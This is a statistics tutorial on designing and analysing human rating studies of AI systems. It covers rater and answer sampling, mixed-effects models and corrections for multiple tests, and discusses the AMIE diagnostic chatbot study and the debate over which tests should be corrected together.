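If the ratings were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/m. The correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the **design effect**, which here is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the **effective sample size**, the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative. The team's effective sample size is 200 / 6.7, or about 30.

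| Raters per version | Answers per rater | Ratings | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Collecting five times as many ratings from the same ten people barely increases the effective sample size, because you still can't tell whether those ten are more generous than people in general. Spreading the original 200 ratings over 40 people triples it.

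A t-test that treats all 200 ratings as independent uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √6.7, or 2.6. Even if the two versions did not differ, the test would give a significant result about 45% of the time. The simplest fix is to average each person's ratings and run the t-test on the 10 averages per version.

Another option is to have every rater judge both versions. A generous rater then raises both averages equally, so the generosity cancels out of the difference. But raters can also differ in which version they prefer, and this variation stays in the difference. If half of all people strongly prefer one version and half strongly prefer the other, a sample of ten could easily contain seven who prefer the same one, and having them rate more answers would not correct the imbalance.

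### Answers are a sample too

Averaging each person's ratings still leaves a similar problem with the answers. If all ten raters see the same 20 answers, and a few happen to be unusually good, every rater's average goes up, and recruiting more raters would not correct this. If the team showed thousands of people the same two conversations, one from each version of the assistant, it would learn very precisely which conversation people trust more, but very little about the two versions.

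In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating the participants in their experiments as a sample of people, but treating the words they had chosen to test as if they were the whole language. Howcroft and Rieser apply the same reasoning to computer-generated text, where raters and texts are both samples and researchers want conclusions that extend beyond them.

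A **mixed-effects model** takes both into account. In a study where every rater sees both systems answer the same prompts, it describes a rating as

rating = β₀ + β₁S + (u₀ + u₁S) + (w₀ + w₁S) + e

S is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. The constants β₀ and β₁, called fixed effects, are the first system's average rating and the difference between the systems, which is what the study is meant to estimate. The other terms, called random effects, vary from rater to rater or from prompt to prompt and average zero:

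- u₀ is how generous a particular rater is, and u₁ is how much more than average that rater prefers the second system.
- w₀ is how highly people rate the answers to a particular prompt, and w₁ is how much better than average the second system does on it.
- e is everything else that affects a single rating.

The software estimates how much each of these terms varies and uses that to calculate the standard error of β₁. If raters differ a lot in which system they prefer, the standard error depends mainly on the number of raters, however many ratings each one gives. If different people rate each system, the data can't separate u₁ from u₀, so the researchers leave u₁ out.

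The same terms fit into an ordered probit model, where they shift the hidden opinion instead of the rating:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β₁S − (u₀ + u₁S) − (w₀ + w₁S))

This model accounts for both unequal steps between ratings and repeated raters and answers, but it can't make up for having very few raters. With three raters, it has to estimate how much people in general differ from one another using only those three.

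### False positives in studies of summaries

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how much the wrong analysis distorts results. They first surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a system for summarising text and tested it with human raters. Of these, 32 reported no statistical evaluation, and most of the rest used tests that assume independent ratings. Only 26 of the 95 rating studies in these papers fully described how many people took part and who rated what.

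Steen and Markert then ran their own study, in which sixty people rated summaries of 100 news articles on 7-point scales for coherence and for repetition. Each article had five summaries, four by different systems and one reference summary, and three people rated each summary. Steen and Markert used a mixed-effects model for ordinal data, similar to the one above, to estimate how much raters differ in generosity and in which system they prefer, and how much the systems' performance varies between articles.

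Next they simulated studies in which the systems were equally good on average but the differences between raters and between articles remained. Every simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary. When the same three people rated everything, an ordinary t-test found a significant difference in about 40% of studies instead of the expected 5%. With 60 raters, as in the real study, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each person rated the summaries of a single article and the researchers averaged the ratings for each article.

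The 40% figure is simulated, but it is based on real differences between raters and is close to the 45% in the invented example. A p-value just below 0.05 from a t-test on hundreds of ratings by three people therefore deserves almost no weight.

A study can be useful even when its raters disagree. Agreement on the coherence of individual summaries was low, at 0.22 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet when Steen and Markert repeatedly split the data into halves with different raters and articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. With enough raters, individual quirks largely average out. Most of the repetition ratings were 7, the top of the scale, which illustrates the earlier problem with averages.

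### More raters or more answers

A researcher with a fixed budget must decide how to divide it between raters and answers. Many papers on this subject call each rated text an "item", which is not the same as a Likert item.

Suppose that R raters all rate the same A answers from a system. The variance of the system's average rating is then

σ²(raters)/R + σ²(answers)/A + σ²(rest)/(R × A)

The first term shrinks only with more raters and the second only with more answers, so whether it helps more to add raters or answers depends on which of the two varies more. The table gives the effective sample size in two invented cases. In one case, differences between raters account for 30% of the variance in ratings and differences between answers for 10%, and in the other these figures are swapped.

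| Design | Ratings | Raters vary more | Answers vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, same 20 answers | 200 | 26 | 36 |
| 20 raters, same 20 answers | 400 | 47 | 47 |
| 10 raters, same 40 answers | 400 | 29 | 53 |
| 40 raters, 5 different answers each | 200 | 91 | 143 |

The last design does best in both cases, with half as many ratings as the two before it. Each answer gets only one rating, so the 200 ratings cover 40 people and 200 answers. Steen and Markert also found in simulations that one rating per summary always gave more power than several at the same cost. They relied on a 2017 analysis by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, which proves the general result for mixed-effects models. This design suits studies of AI systems well because a chatbot can produce extra answers for almost nothing, while recruiting and instructing more people costs money.

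#### Evidence from translation

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) compared study designs using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations. Three professional translators had marked the errors in each document. The team repeatedly drew smaller studies from these data and checked whether every significant difference in one study was in the same direction in another. Rating each document once was consistently more reliable than rating half as many documents twice.

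How translators were assigned mattered even more. Results were far more stable when the same translator judged all the systems' versions of a document than when assignment was unrestricted. For English to German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking. Rescaling each translator's scores to the same average and spread also helped, mainly in studies that had not assigned translators this way. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not apply to untrained raters, who probably differ more from one another than professionals who follow detailed guidelines.

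#### The advice to use ten raters per answer

Other recent work seems to recommend the opposite. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that three to five raters per test example are too few and that at least ten are needed. Korn and Welty (2026), two of the study's researchers, are more cautious in their Google post, *Building better AI benchmarks*, writing that researchers "often need more than 10 raters per item".

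*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind both, supports a narrower claim. It examines how many human labels researchers need to tell which of two models is closer to human judgement, when the models label texts, for instance as toxic or not. The team simulated a good model and a worse one, and looked for the smallest number of human labels that would reveal the difference. The paper does not cover studies in which people rate the answers of two chatbots.

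The result depended on how they scored the models. Accuracy measures how often a model's most common label matches the most common human label. On a set of social media comments, this score needed 2,500 labels, and one rater per comment was best. Another score compared the share of each label, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". It needed only 1,000 labels, with 120 raters per comment. The Decoder and the Google post both explain this difference further down, but a reader who remembers only "at least ten" would miss it.

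A design with 1,000 labels and 120 raters per comment covers only about eight comments. That can work in the simulation because the worse model is worse on nearly every comment, so almost any eight will show the difference. Real systems often do well on some prompts and badly on others, so eight prompts would be a risky sample.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found a similar pattern with numerical ratings. More raters per text helped when the score was the average size of a model's errors, while more texts helped when the score was the number of texts on which one model came closer than the other to the human average.

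Both of these papers treat ratings of different texts as independent, even when the same person gave them. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption. It uses datasets that identify who gave each rating, including one in which 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings from that set, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave which rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. For the social media comments, accounting for raters increased the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

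The best number of raters per text also rose for some scores, for example from 40 to 100 for the average error on the chatbot conversations. But these designs give every text to many raters, so they don't test using many raters who each judge different texts.

Ten or more ratings per answer make sense when the research question is about individual answers or disagreement among raters, such as whether a minority of users finds a particular reply offensive. The team in the invented example wants to know which version people trust more on average. It would learn more from 200 ratings if it recruited 40 people and had each rate one version's answers to five prompts that nobody else gets. If it can collect two ratings per prompt, the same person should rate both versions' answers.

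## How corrections for multiple tests work

Even a test that correctly accounts for repeated raters and answers gives a false positive in 5% of studies where there is no difference to find. The invented team ran twelve tests. If its two versions did not differ on any item and the tests were independent, the probability of no false positives would be 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the team would get at least one in 46% of such studies.

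Corrections for multiple tests reduce this risk by requiring smaller p-values, at a cost in power.

### Two error rates

A **family of tests** is a group of tests for which researchers control a shared error rate. Researchers disagree about which tests belong in the same family, but the calculations here treat the tests on all twelve items as one family.

The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. If a method keeps this rate at or below 5%, no more than one study in 20 will have any false positives in the long run, however many of the twelve null hypotheses are true.

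Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard. The **false discovery rate** is the share of significant results that are false positives, averaged over many repetitions of the study, with the share counted as zero when nothing is significant. Keeping the rate at or below 5% limits only this average, so the share in a single study can be much higher. If a study has four significant results, for example, one false positive makes the share 25%.

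When every null hypothesis is true, every significant result is a false positive, so V/R is 1 whenever there are any significant results, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a method that controls only that rate can declare more results significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg argue that the right choice depends on how much damage one mistake does. If researchers compare several new treatments with a standard one and adopt a single winner, one false positive may lead them to adopt a useless treatment, so they need family-wise control. If they compare one treatment with a control on many outcomes, their conclusion that the treatment is better overall may be right even if one significant result is false. The invented team's conclusion is specifically about trust, so a limit on the average share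 of errors among twelve items gives the team little assurance about that item.

### Three corrections applied to the twelve ratings

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result is significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Each true null hypothesis then has at most that chance of producing a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive across the twelve tests is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most 5%.

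Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed the threshold after each success:

1. Put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise declare it significant and compare the next with 0.05/11, then the next with 0.05/10, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That result and all later ones are non-significant.

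The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** controls the false discovery rate and starts from the other end:

1. Put the p-values in the same order and number them from 1 to 12.
2. Give number i the threshold i × 0.05/12.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold.
4. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

The table shows the thresholds for the six items with p-values below 0.05. The other six fail under every method.

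| Item | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thoroughness | 0.002 | 0.0042 (pass) | 0.0042 (pass) | 0.0042 (pass) |
| 2. Detail | 0.0044 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 (pass) | 0.0083 (pass) |
| 3. Politeness | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 (pass) |
| 4. Clarity | 0.015 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 (pass) |
| 5. Trust | 0.034 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6. Would use again | 0.046 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |

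Six items are significant without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Trust is not significant under any of the three corrections. Thoroughness and detail, the items that longer answers would most obviously improve, are the most robust to correction.

Statistical software often reports adjusted p-values instead, which researchers can compare directly with 0.05. The adjusted p-values for trust are 0.41 with Bonferroni, 0.27 with Holm and 0.08 with Benjamini–Hochberg.

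#### Why Holm's method is never less powerful

Holm's first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's and the later ones are higher, so it rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. It still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose that four of the twelve null hypotheses are true. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all four of their p-values are above 0.05/4. If they are, then when Holm's procedure reaches the first of the four, it has rejected at most the eight false null hypotheses, so it is still dividing 0.05 by at least four. The threshold is therefore no higher than 0.05/4, and the procedure stops before it rejects a true null hypothesis. The same reasoning works for any number of true null hypotheses.

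Holm's method improves most on Bonferroni when several effects are obvious. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four effects are very large, two are three standard errors from zero and four are absent. Bonferroni detects both of the middle-sized effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's method does so with probability 0.565. Holm concluded that his method should replace Bonferroni wherever researchers use Bonferroni for tests.

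But it does not produce narrower confidence intervals. If the team wants twelve intervals that all contain their true values in at least 95% of studies, it still has to use 0.05/12 for each. The interval for the difference in trust then runs from −0.38 to 2.32 points, instead of 0.08 to 1.87.

#### How one result can help another pass

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether trust is significant depends partly on items unrelated to trust. Suppose the team had added ten more questions about length and detail, and all ten had produced tiny p-values. Trust would then be number 15 of 22, with a threshold of 15 × 0.05/22 = 0.0341, and its p-value of 0.034 would pass even though the evidence about trust had not changed.

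Benjamini and Hochberg give a similar example, a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One group of tests covered 15 outcomes, and the trial's report claimed a reduction in deaths with p = 0.0095. Only three outcomes, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding, pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the result on deaths also passes, because it has the fourth-smallest p-value and so faces a threshold of 0.0133. Benjamini and Hochberg consider the claim justified on this basis. But it passes partly because the results on allergies and bleeding were so clear, and a reader who cares mainly about deaths has reason to want a stricter test of that outcome.

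### Ratings that rise and fall together

The 46% figure assumes independent tests, but the same 40 people answered all twelve items, and someone who likes an assistant tends to rate it highly on most of them. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analysed ratings of 776 conversations with AI models. Overall satisfaction correlated with four more specific ratings at 0.63 to 0.78, and two of those, response quality and task effectiveness, correlated with each other at 0.79.

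Suppose that the invented team's items all have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, and that its two versions do not differ on any of them. A normal approximation gives these probabilities:

| | Independent items | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false positive, no correction | 46% | 23% |
| At least one false positive, Bonferroni | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Six or more false positives in the same direction, no correction | less than one in a million | 3% |

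Correlation between items makes a study less likely to produce any false positives, so Bonferroni becomes stricter than it needs to be. But when false positives occur, they tend to occur together. With this correlation, six significant differences that all favour the same version would appear by chance in about one study in 35, which makes them about as surprising as a single p-value of 0.03. If the items were independent, the same six differences would be overwhelming evidence.

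#### What each method assumes

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate however the outcomes are related, as long as each p-value is valid by itself. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a high value of one test statistic never makes high values of the others less likely. One-sided tests of normally distributed statistics satisfy this condition if none of the statistics are negatively correlated.

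Most rating studies use two-sided tests. Simulations had suggested that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) within its target when such tests are correlated, but Dobriban's *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that the FDR can exceed the target. Lei's *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) constructs bad cases and derives a lower bound on the worst-case FDR. For two-sided tests with a 5% target, the main terms of this bound give about 5.7%. The true worst case could be higher, but Lei chose the correlations to inflate the FDR, and nothing suggests that ordinary questionnaires behave this way. The result is therefore a weak reason to avoid the procedure in a rating study.

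The share of false positives can average 5% and still differ widely between studies. According to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026), earlier research found that weak dependence between tests mainly affects how much this share varies. Many studies may have no false positives while a few have several.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also offer a version that is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the 5% target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12 = 3.10. In the invented study, this leaves nothing significant, not even thoroughness, so here it is stricter than Bonferroni. Researchers who want validity under any dependence would do better with Holm. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2025) instead adjusts the p-values for the correlations between the tests, which improved power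 in their simulations.

#### Permutation methods

Westfall and Young's permutation method, which they set out in a 1993 book, measures the effect of the correlation from the data and so avoids Bonferroni's excess strictness. The invented team would use it as follows:

1. Calculate the t-statistic for each of the twelve items.
2. Shuffle the version labels among the 40 people, keeping each person's twelve ratings together.
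3. Recalculate the twelve t-statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat the shuffling several thousand times.
5. For each item, find the share of shuffles in which the largest t-statistic was at least as big as the item's real one. This share is the item's adjusted p-value.

Shuffling removes any link between version and ratings but keeps the correlations between items. If the items are very highly correlated, the largest of twelve t-statistics is not much bigger than a typical one, and the correction is mild. With a correlation of 0.7, the threshold would be about 0.008, nearly twice Bonferroni's 0.0042. A refined version relaxes the threshold after each significant result, as Holm's method does, but politeness (p = 0.011) would still miss the threshold of about 0.009. The team would keep the same two items as with Holm.

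The method assumes that if the version made no difference, ratings would have the same distribution under either version. If a few raters each score many answers, the team would also have to shuffle whole raters rather than single ratings.

### What correction costs in power

For a true effect of half a standard deviation, the cost of a Bonferroni correction is approximately:

| Number of tests | Threshold | Power with 20 people per version | People per version for 80% power |
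|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 34% | 64 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 19% | 86 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 9% | 112 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 3% | 140 |

If all twelve items had true effects of this size, the team would detect about four on average without a correction and about one with Bonferroni. Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg detect somewhat more than Bonferroni, but no method can detect many of these effects in a study this small.

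In the last column, going from one test to twelve requires 75% more people, and going from twelve to 50 requires only another 25%. A researcher who can recruit a large sample can therefore correct for many outcomes with a moderate increase in sample size. But a small study has little power to begin with, and each additional outcome reduces it further.

### Ways to run fewer tests

#### One combined score

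The team could average the twelve ratings for each person and run a single test at the 0.05 level. If stating uncertainty raises every item by half a standard deviation and the items have a correlation of 0.7, the effect on the average is 0.59 standard deviations, because averaging removes some of the noise. With 20 people per version, the test has 44% power, compared with 9% for each item under Bonferroni.

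This gain disappears if the effect is narrow. If trust alone rose by half a standard deviation, the average of twelve items would rise by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small for a study of this size to detect.

If all twelve observed differences favour the uncertain version, the team's combined score has a p-value of about 0.048 with a correlation of 0.7. That would support the claim that people had a better overall impression of the uncertain version, but not a claim about trust, because thoroughness and detail contribute more to the difference. A combined score of three or four items all about trust would suit the team's hypothesis much better, and would be a proper Likert scale.

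#### A global test

A global test checks whether all the null hypotheses are true. One such test, which the statistician R. J. Simes published in 1986, is significant if any p-value meets its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. Simes's test is significant in the invented study, so the team can conclude that the versions differ in at least one way. Benjamini and Yekutieli stress that researchers can't use such a result to say which individual hypotheses are false. The conclusion is also almost useless to the team, since nobody doubted that people would notice answers that were 40% longer.

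#### A fixed order

The team can also list its outcomes in order of importance before collecting data, then test each in turn at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first non-significant result. This controls the family-wise error rate because a false positive can occur only if the first true null hypothesis on the list is rejected, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

The result depends heavily on the order:

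- With trust first and perceived honesty second, trust passes at 0.034, honesty fails at 0.21, and the team has to stop. It can't claim an effect on thoroughness, although that item has the smallest p-value.
- With trust, thoroughness and detail first, all three pass.
- With perceived honesty first, nothing passes.

This is the only one of these methods under which the team could call its trust result significant, and it is valid only if the team chose the order without seeing the data. Otherwise, the team could look at the twelve p-values and pick an order that puts trust first.

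### Comparing several models at once

The number of tests also grows when a study compares more than two systems. The two-by-two experiment on uncertainty and length has four systems, which make six pairs, so it would allow 72 pairwise tests on the twelve items. If the systems did not differ, an average of 3.6 of those tests would still be significant.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false positive in 19% of simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but the pairs share models, so their results are related. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

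The paper also tests six real models, all small by current standards, on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Without a correction, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and 3 remained significant with either Bonferroni or Holm. A mixed-effects model confirmed two of the three but gave the other a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Whether one model was judged better than another therefore depended on which of two reasonable analyses was used. Rankings based on human ratings would have the same problem as these rankings based on accuracy.

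Mandujano Reyes recommends a global test of whether the models differ at all, followed by corrected tests of the pairs. The correction is needed even after a significant global test, though researchers sometimes cite that result as a reason to omit it. If one of six models is terrible and the other five are equally good, the terrible model will make the global test significant nearly every time, but the ten uncorrected comparisons among the other five can still produce false positives.

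### Fifty-eight ratings of a medical chatbot

A well-known study of a medical AI system used far more outcomes than the invented team. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a chatbot that Google built to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. Twenty actors played patients in 149 scenarios. In each scenario the actor had two text conversations, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors then rated both consultations on 26 questions, which the paper calls axes, and specialist physicians rated them on 32. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published a larger version of the study in *Nature*:

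| | Preprint (2024) | Published version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| Specialists rating each scenario | 1 | 3 |
| AMIE significantly better, specialists | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| AMIE significantly better, patient actors | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

Both versions control the false discovery rate. The published paper does not make clear whether the correction covered the two sets of ratings together or separately, but the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is about 0.047 either way (30 × 0.05/32 with 30 of 32 results significant, and 55 × 0.05/58 with 55 of 58). When nearly every result is significant, the procedure is almost the same as no correction. This is appropriate, because if most effects are real there are few false positives to remove. But "corrected" does not mean that each of the 55 results passed a demanding test. Under Holm, the 30th smallest of the 32 p-values would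 have had to be 0.0167 or less.

The count also treats all axes as equally important. In the published version, the specialists' ratings showed no significant difference on two axes: whether the advice to seek further care was appropriate and whether the consultation was free of invented information. Many doctors would consider these more important than several of the 30 axes on which AMIE did better. The paper describes AMIE as "non-inferior" on the remaining axes, and the follow-up *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) repeats that description. But the *Nature* paper tested for differences. Supporting non-inferiority would have required a one-sided equivalence test with a stated margin.

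#### Why 55 agreeing results are not 55 confirmations

Some agreement between axes is probably genuine, since a physician who listens well may also explain things well. But a good overall impression can also raise ratings of specific qualities. Psychologists have known this since at least 1920, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. In the 29,347 rated chatbot answers they analyzed, features such as length and formatting were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of the qualities a survey had asked people about.

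The formula for the effective number of ratings gives an idea of how much the axes could repeat one another. If each pair of the 26 patient-actor axes had a correlation of 0.7, averaging all 26 would reduce noise only as much as averaging 26 / (1 + 25 × 0.7) = 1.4 independent axes. The true correlations could be lower, and a table of them would let readers judge how much the axes overlap.

Agreement between raters does not answer this question. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), the three specialists agreed substantially on 31 of the 32 axes about whether AMIE did at least as well as the physician. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one unusual specialist. But three specialists who all liked AMIE's style could agree on every axis for that reason alone.

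AMIE wrote much more than the physicians and gave more structured answers, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain its higher ratings for empathy. A confound like this could raise dozens of ratings at once, and no correction for multiple tests would remove it.

The diagnoses provide more separate evidence because each scenario had a known answer. Specialists found the right diagnosis in AMIE's lists significantly more often than in the physicians' lists, at every cutoff from the first suggestion to the first ten. These ten comparisons are not independent either, since a list with the right diagnosis first counts as right in all ten, but they are good evidence that AMIE diagnosed better in these scenarios. The ratings are also good evidence that people preferred AMIE's text-chat consultations, but much weaker evidence that it was better at each of 55 separate skills.

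Researchers could test whether AMIE shows more empathy as well as giving clearer explanations by asking one group to rate only empathy and another to rate only clarity. One person's overall impression could then no longer affect both ratings, though AMIE's longer answers could still influence both groups.

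## Which tests should be counted together

Every correction for multiple testing depends on how many tests are counted together, and no formula determines that number. If trust was the only outcome the invented team had planned to test, its p-value of 0.034 is significant. If trust was one of twelve items, any of which could have become the team's finding, the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 0.41. Even with only two tests, the result is not significant, because the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

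The right number depends partly on what the team would have accepted as success:

| What would have counted as success | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher trust, the only planned outcome | 0.05 | Success (0.034) |
| Higher trust or higher perceived honesty | 0.025 each | Failure (0.034 and 0.21) |
| Higher trust and higher perceived honesty | 0.05 each | Failure (honesty is at 0.21) |
| A difference on any of the twelve items | 0.0042 each | Success (thoroughness is at 0.002) |

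The third row is closest to the team's claim that people trust the uncertain version more because it seems honest. The last row counts as a success only for the claim that the versions differ in some way.

### Rothman's case against routine correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that corrections prevent false positives only by producing more false negatives. He also thinks that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. Scientists assume that nature follows regular laws, so Rothman would rather researchers follow some false leads than miss important findings.

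Correcting for twelve tests does raise the risk of false negatives, cutting the invented team's power to detect a medium effect from 34% to 9%. But Frane (2020) replies in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* that any looser threshold gives more power, so the gain in power alone can't justify a particular one. Frane would recruit more people instead.

The point about the universal null hypothesis is weaker. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods work however many of the effects are real, and the problem they address can arise even when some are. If ten of the twelve differences were real, uncorrected tests of the other two would still produce at least one false positive in nearly 10% of studies.

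Rothman's advice suits a study whose purpose is to find leads. If the team plans to follow up promising results with a second study, a false positive means running one extra study. The advice works less well if a company will redesign its assistant because of the result.

### Claims about any test, every test or one test

Mark Rubin, a psychologist, thinks that whether researchers need a correction depends on what they conclude. In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024), he accepts that they need one if a success on any of several tests would be enough to support their claim, since each test is another chance to be wrong. They don't need one for a claim about a single outcome, because only that outcome's test could wrongly support it. If trust is the same for both versions, the trust test has a 5% chance of a false positive, regardless of the other eleven items.

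A claim that needs every test to succeed does not require a correction for multiple tests. Suppose the team says that both trust and perceived honesty rose, but one of them did not. The results would support the claim only if the test for that rating gave a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance. Requiring every test to succeed does reduce power, though. If both ratings really rose by half a standard deviation, each test would have a 34% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed could be as low as 12%.

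Rubin argues that researchers often correct for one kind of claim and then make another. In one of his examples, 128 people imagined visiting a bookshop where a theft had happened, and some of them imagined doing something else illegal there. The researchers predicted that this second group would be more evasive with the police, and tested two forms of evasion. One p-value was below 0.001 and the other was 0.042. Because they used a corrected threshold of 0.025, the researchers reported only partial support for their hypothesis. Rubin points out that if either form of evasion was enough to support the hypothesis, it had full support. He adds that if the researchers wanted a separate conclusion about each form, both tests passed at the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. He also cites a review of 109 articles that used corrections, all of which interpreted every test separately.

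The statistician Jelle Goeman had already rejected this reasoning in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"*, his 2022 review of Rubin's earlier work. He says the family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in a study, including a claim about one particular outcome. In his example, taken from a cartoon, scientists test whether any of 20 colours of jelly bean causes acne. If no colour does, uncorrected tests produce at least one false claim in 64% of studies. If two colours do, the figure is still 60%. Goeman also finds Rubin's rule illogical because it lets researchers say that mauve jelly beans cause acne but not that at least one colour does.

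Rubin and Goeman are each right about the error rate they describe. Rubin's is how often researchers would wrongly reject a given null hypothesis, and Goeman's is how often a study would contain a false claim. Rubin's rate suits a reader who wants to know about trust and would have seen the trust result whatever it was. Goeman's is more useful to a reader who hears about trust only because that result was significant. Goeman accepts that researchers could defend uncorrected tests if they presented all their results side by side with equal emphasis. Few papers do that in the title and abstract, so leaving the test behind a claim about one outcome uncorrected is safest when the researchers can show that they chose the outcome before seeing the data.

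### The cost of each mistake

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, think the choice of family depends on the study's purpose and on how much harm each kind of error does. In their view, a Bonferroni correction makes sense only if real effects are very unlikely and false positives are so much more harmful than false negatives that power of a few per cent is acceptable. The team's power was 9%, not far above that level.

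They are equally critical of researchers who never correct for multiple comparisons, especially when a study explores many weak possibilities. Greenland's *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) calls condemning all corrections and demanding them almost everywhere "unjustifiable extremes".

Greenland and Hofman often prefer a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together. For the twelve ratings, it would treat the differences as related and pull each one towards their average, pulling the least precise estimates most. A large difference on one item would shrink considerably if the other eleven were near zero, but much less if they were also large. This reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking out the biggest result. Researchers still have to judge how much a mistake matters.

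Context also shows which tests do not belong in a family. Greenland and Hofman call it absurd for a study of diet or workplace chemicals to correct for multiple comparisons by counting its estimates of the effects of age and sex, which nobody expects to resemble the effects under study. Similarly, if the invented team tested whether people had noticed the statements of uncertainty, it would have no reason to count that test with the one on trust, because it would be checking that the experiment worked.

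### Correction as the default

Drug regulators have good reason to be strict, because a company can profit from a false positive. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims for at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works. If success on any one of ten independent outcomes were enough, this chance would rise to about 22%. The agency therefore wants companies to list their primary and secondary outcomes and planned analyses in advance, and to control the error rate across those outcomes. An FDA summary of the guidance exempts exploratory outcomes, because they generally don't support definitive conclusions.

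*Planned Hypothesis Tests Are Not Necessarily Exempt From Multiplicity Adjustment* (Frane, 2015) proposes a rule that researchers outside medicine can use. They should count together all tests whose positive results would each be a discovery by itself. Suppose a study compares a new teaching method with another and also tests for a gender difference and an interaction between method and gender. If the researchers would publish any of the three results, all three tests belong in the family. If their only purpose is to get the new method approved, only the test of the method can lead to a harmful false positive, so it arguably needs no correction.

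The choice of family is still partly subjective, but Frane points out that researchers also have to use judgement when they set a sample size or a threshold. The invented team can ask itself whether it would have written a paper if thoroughness had been the only significant item. If so, the test of thoroughness belongs in the family.

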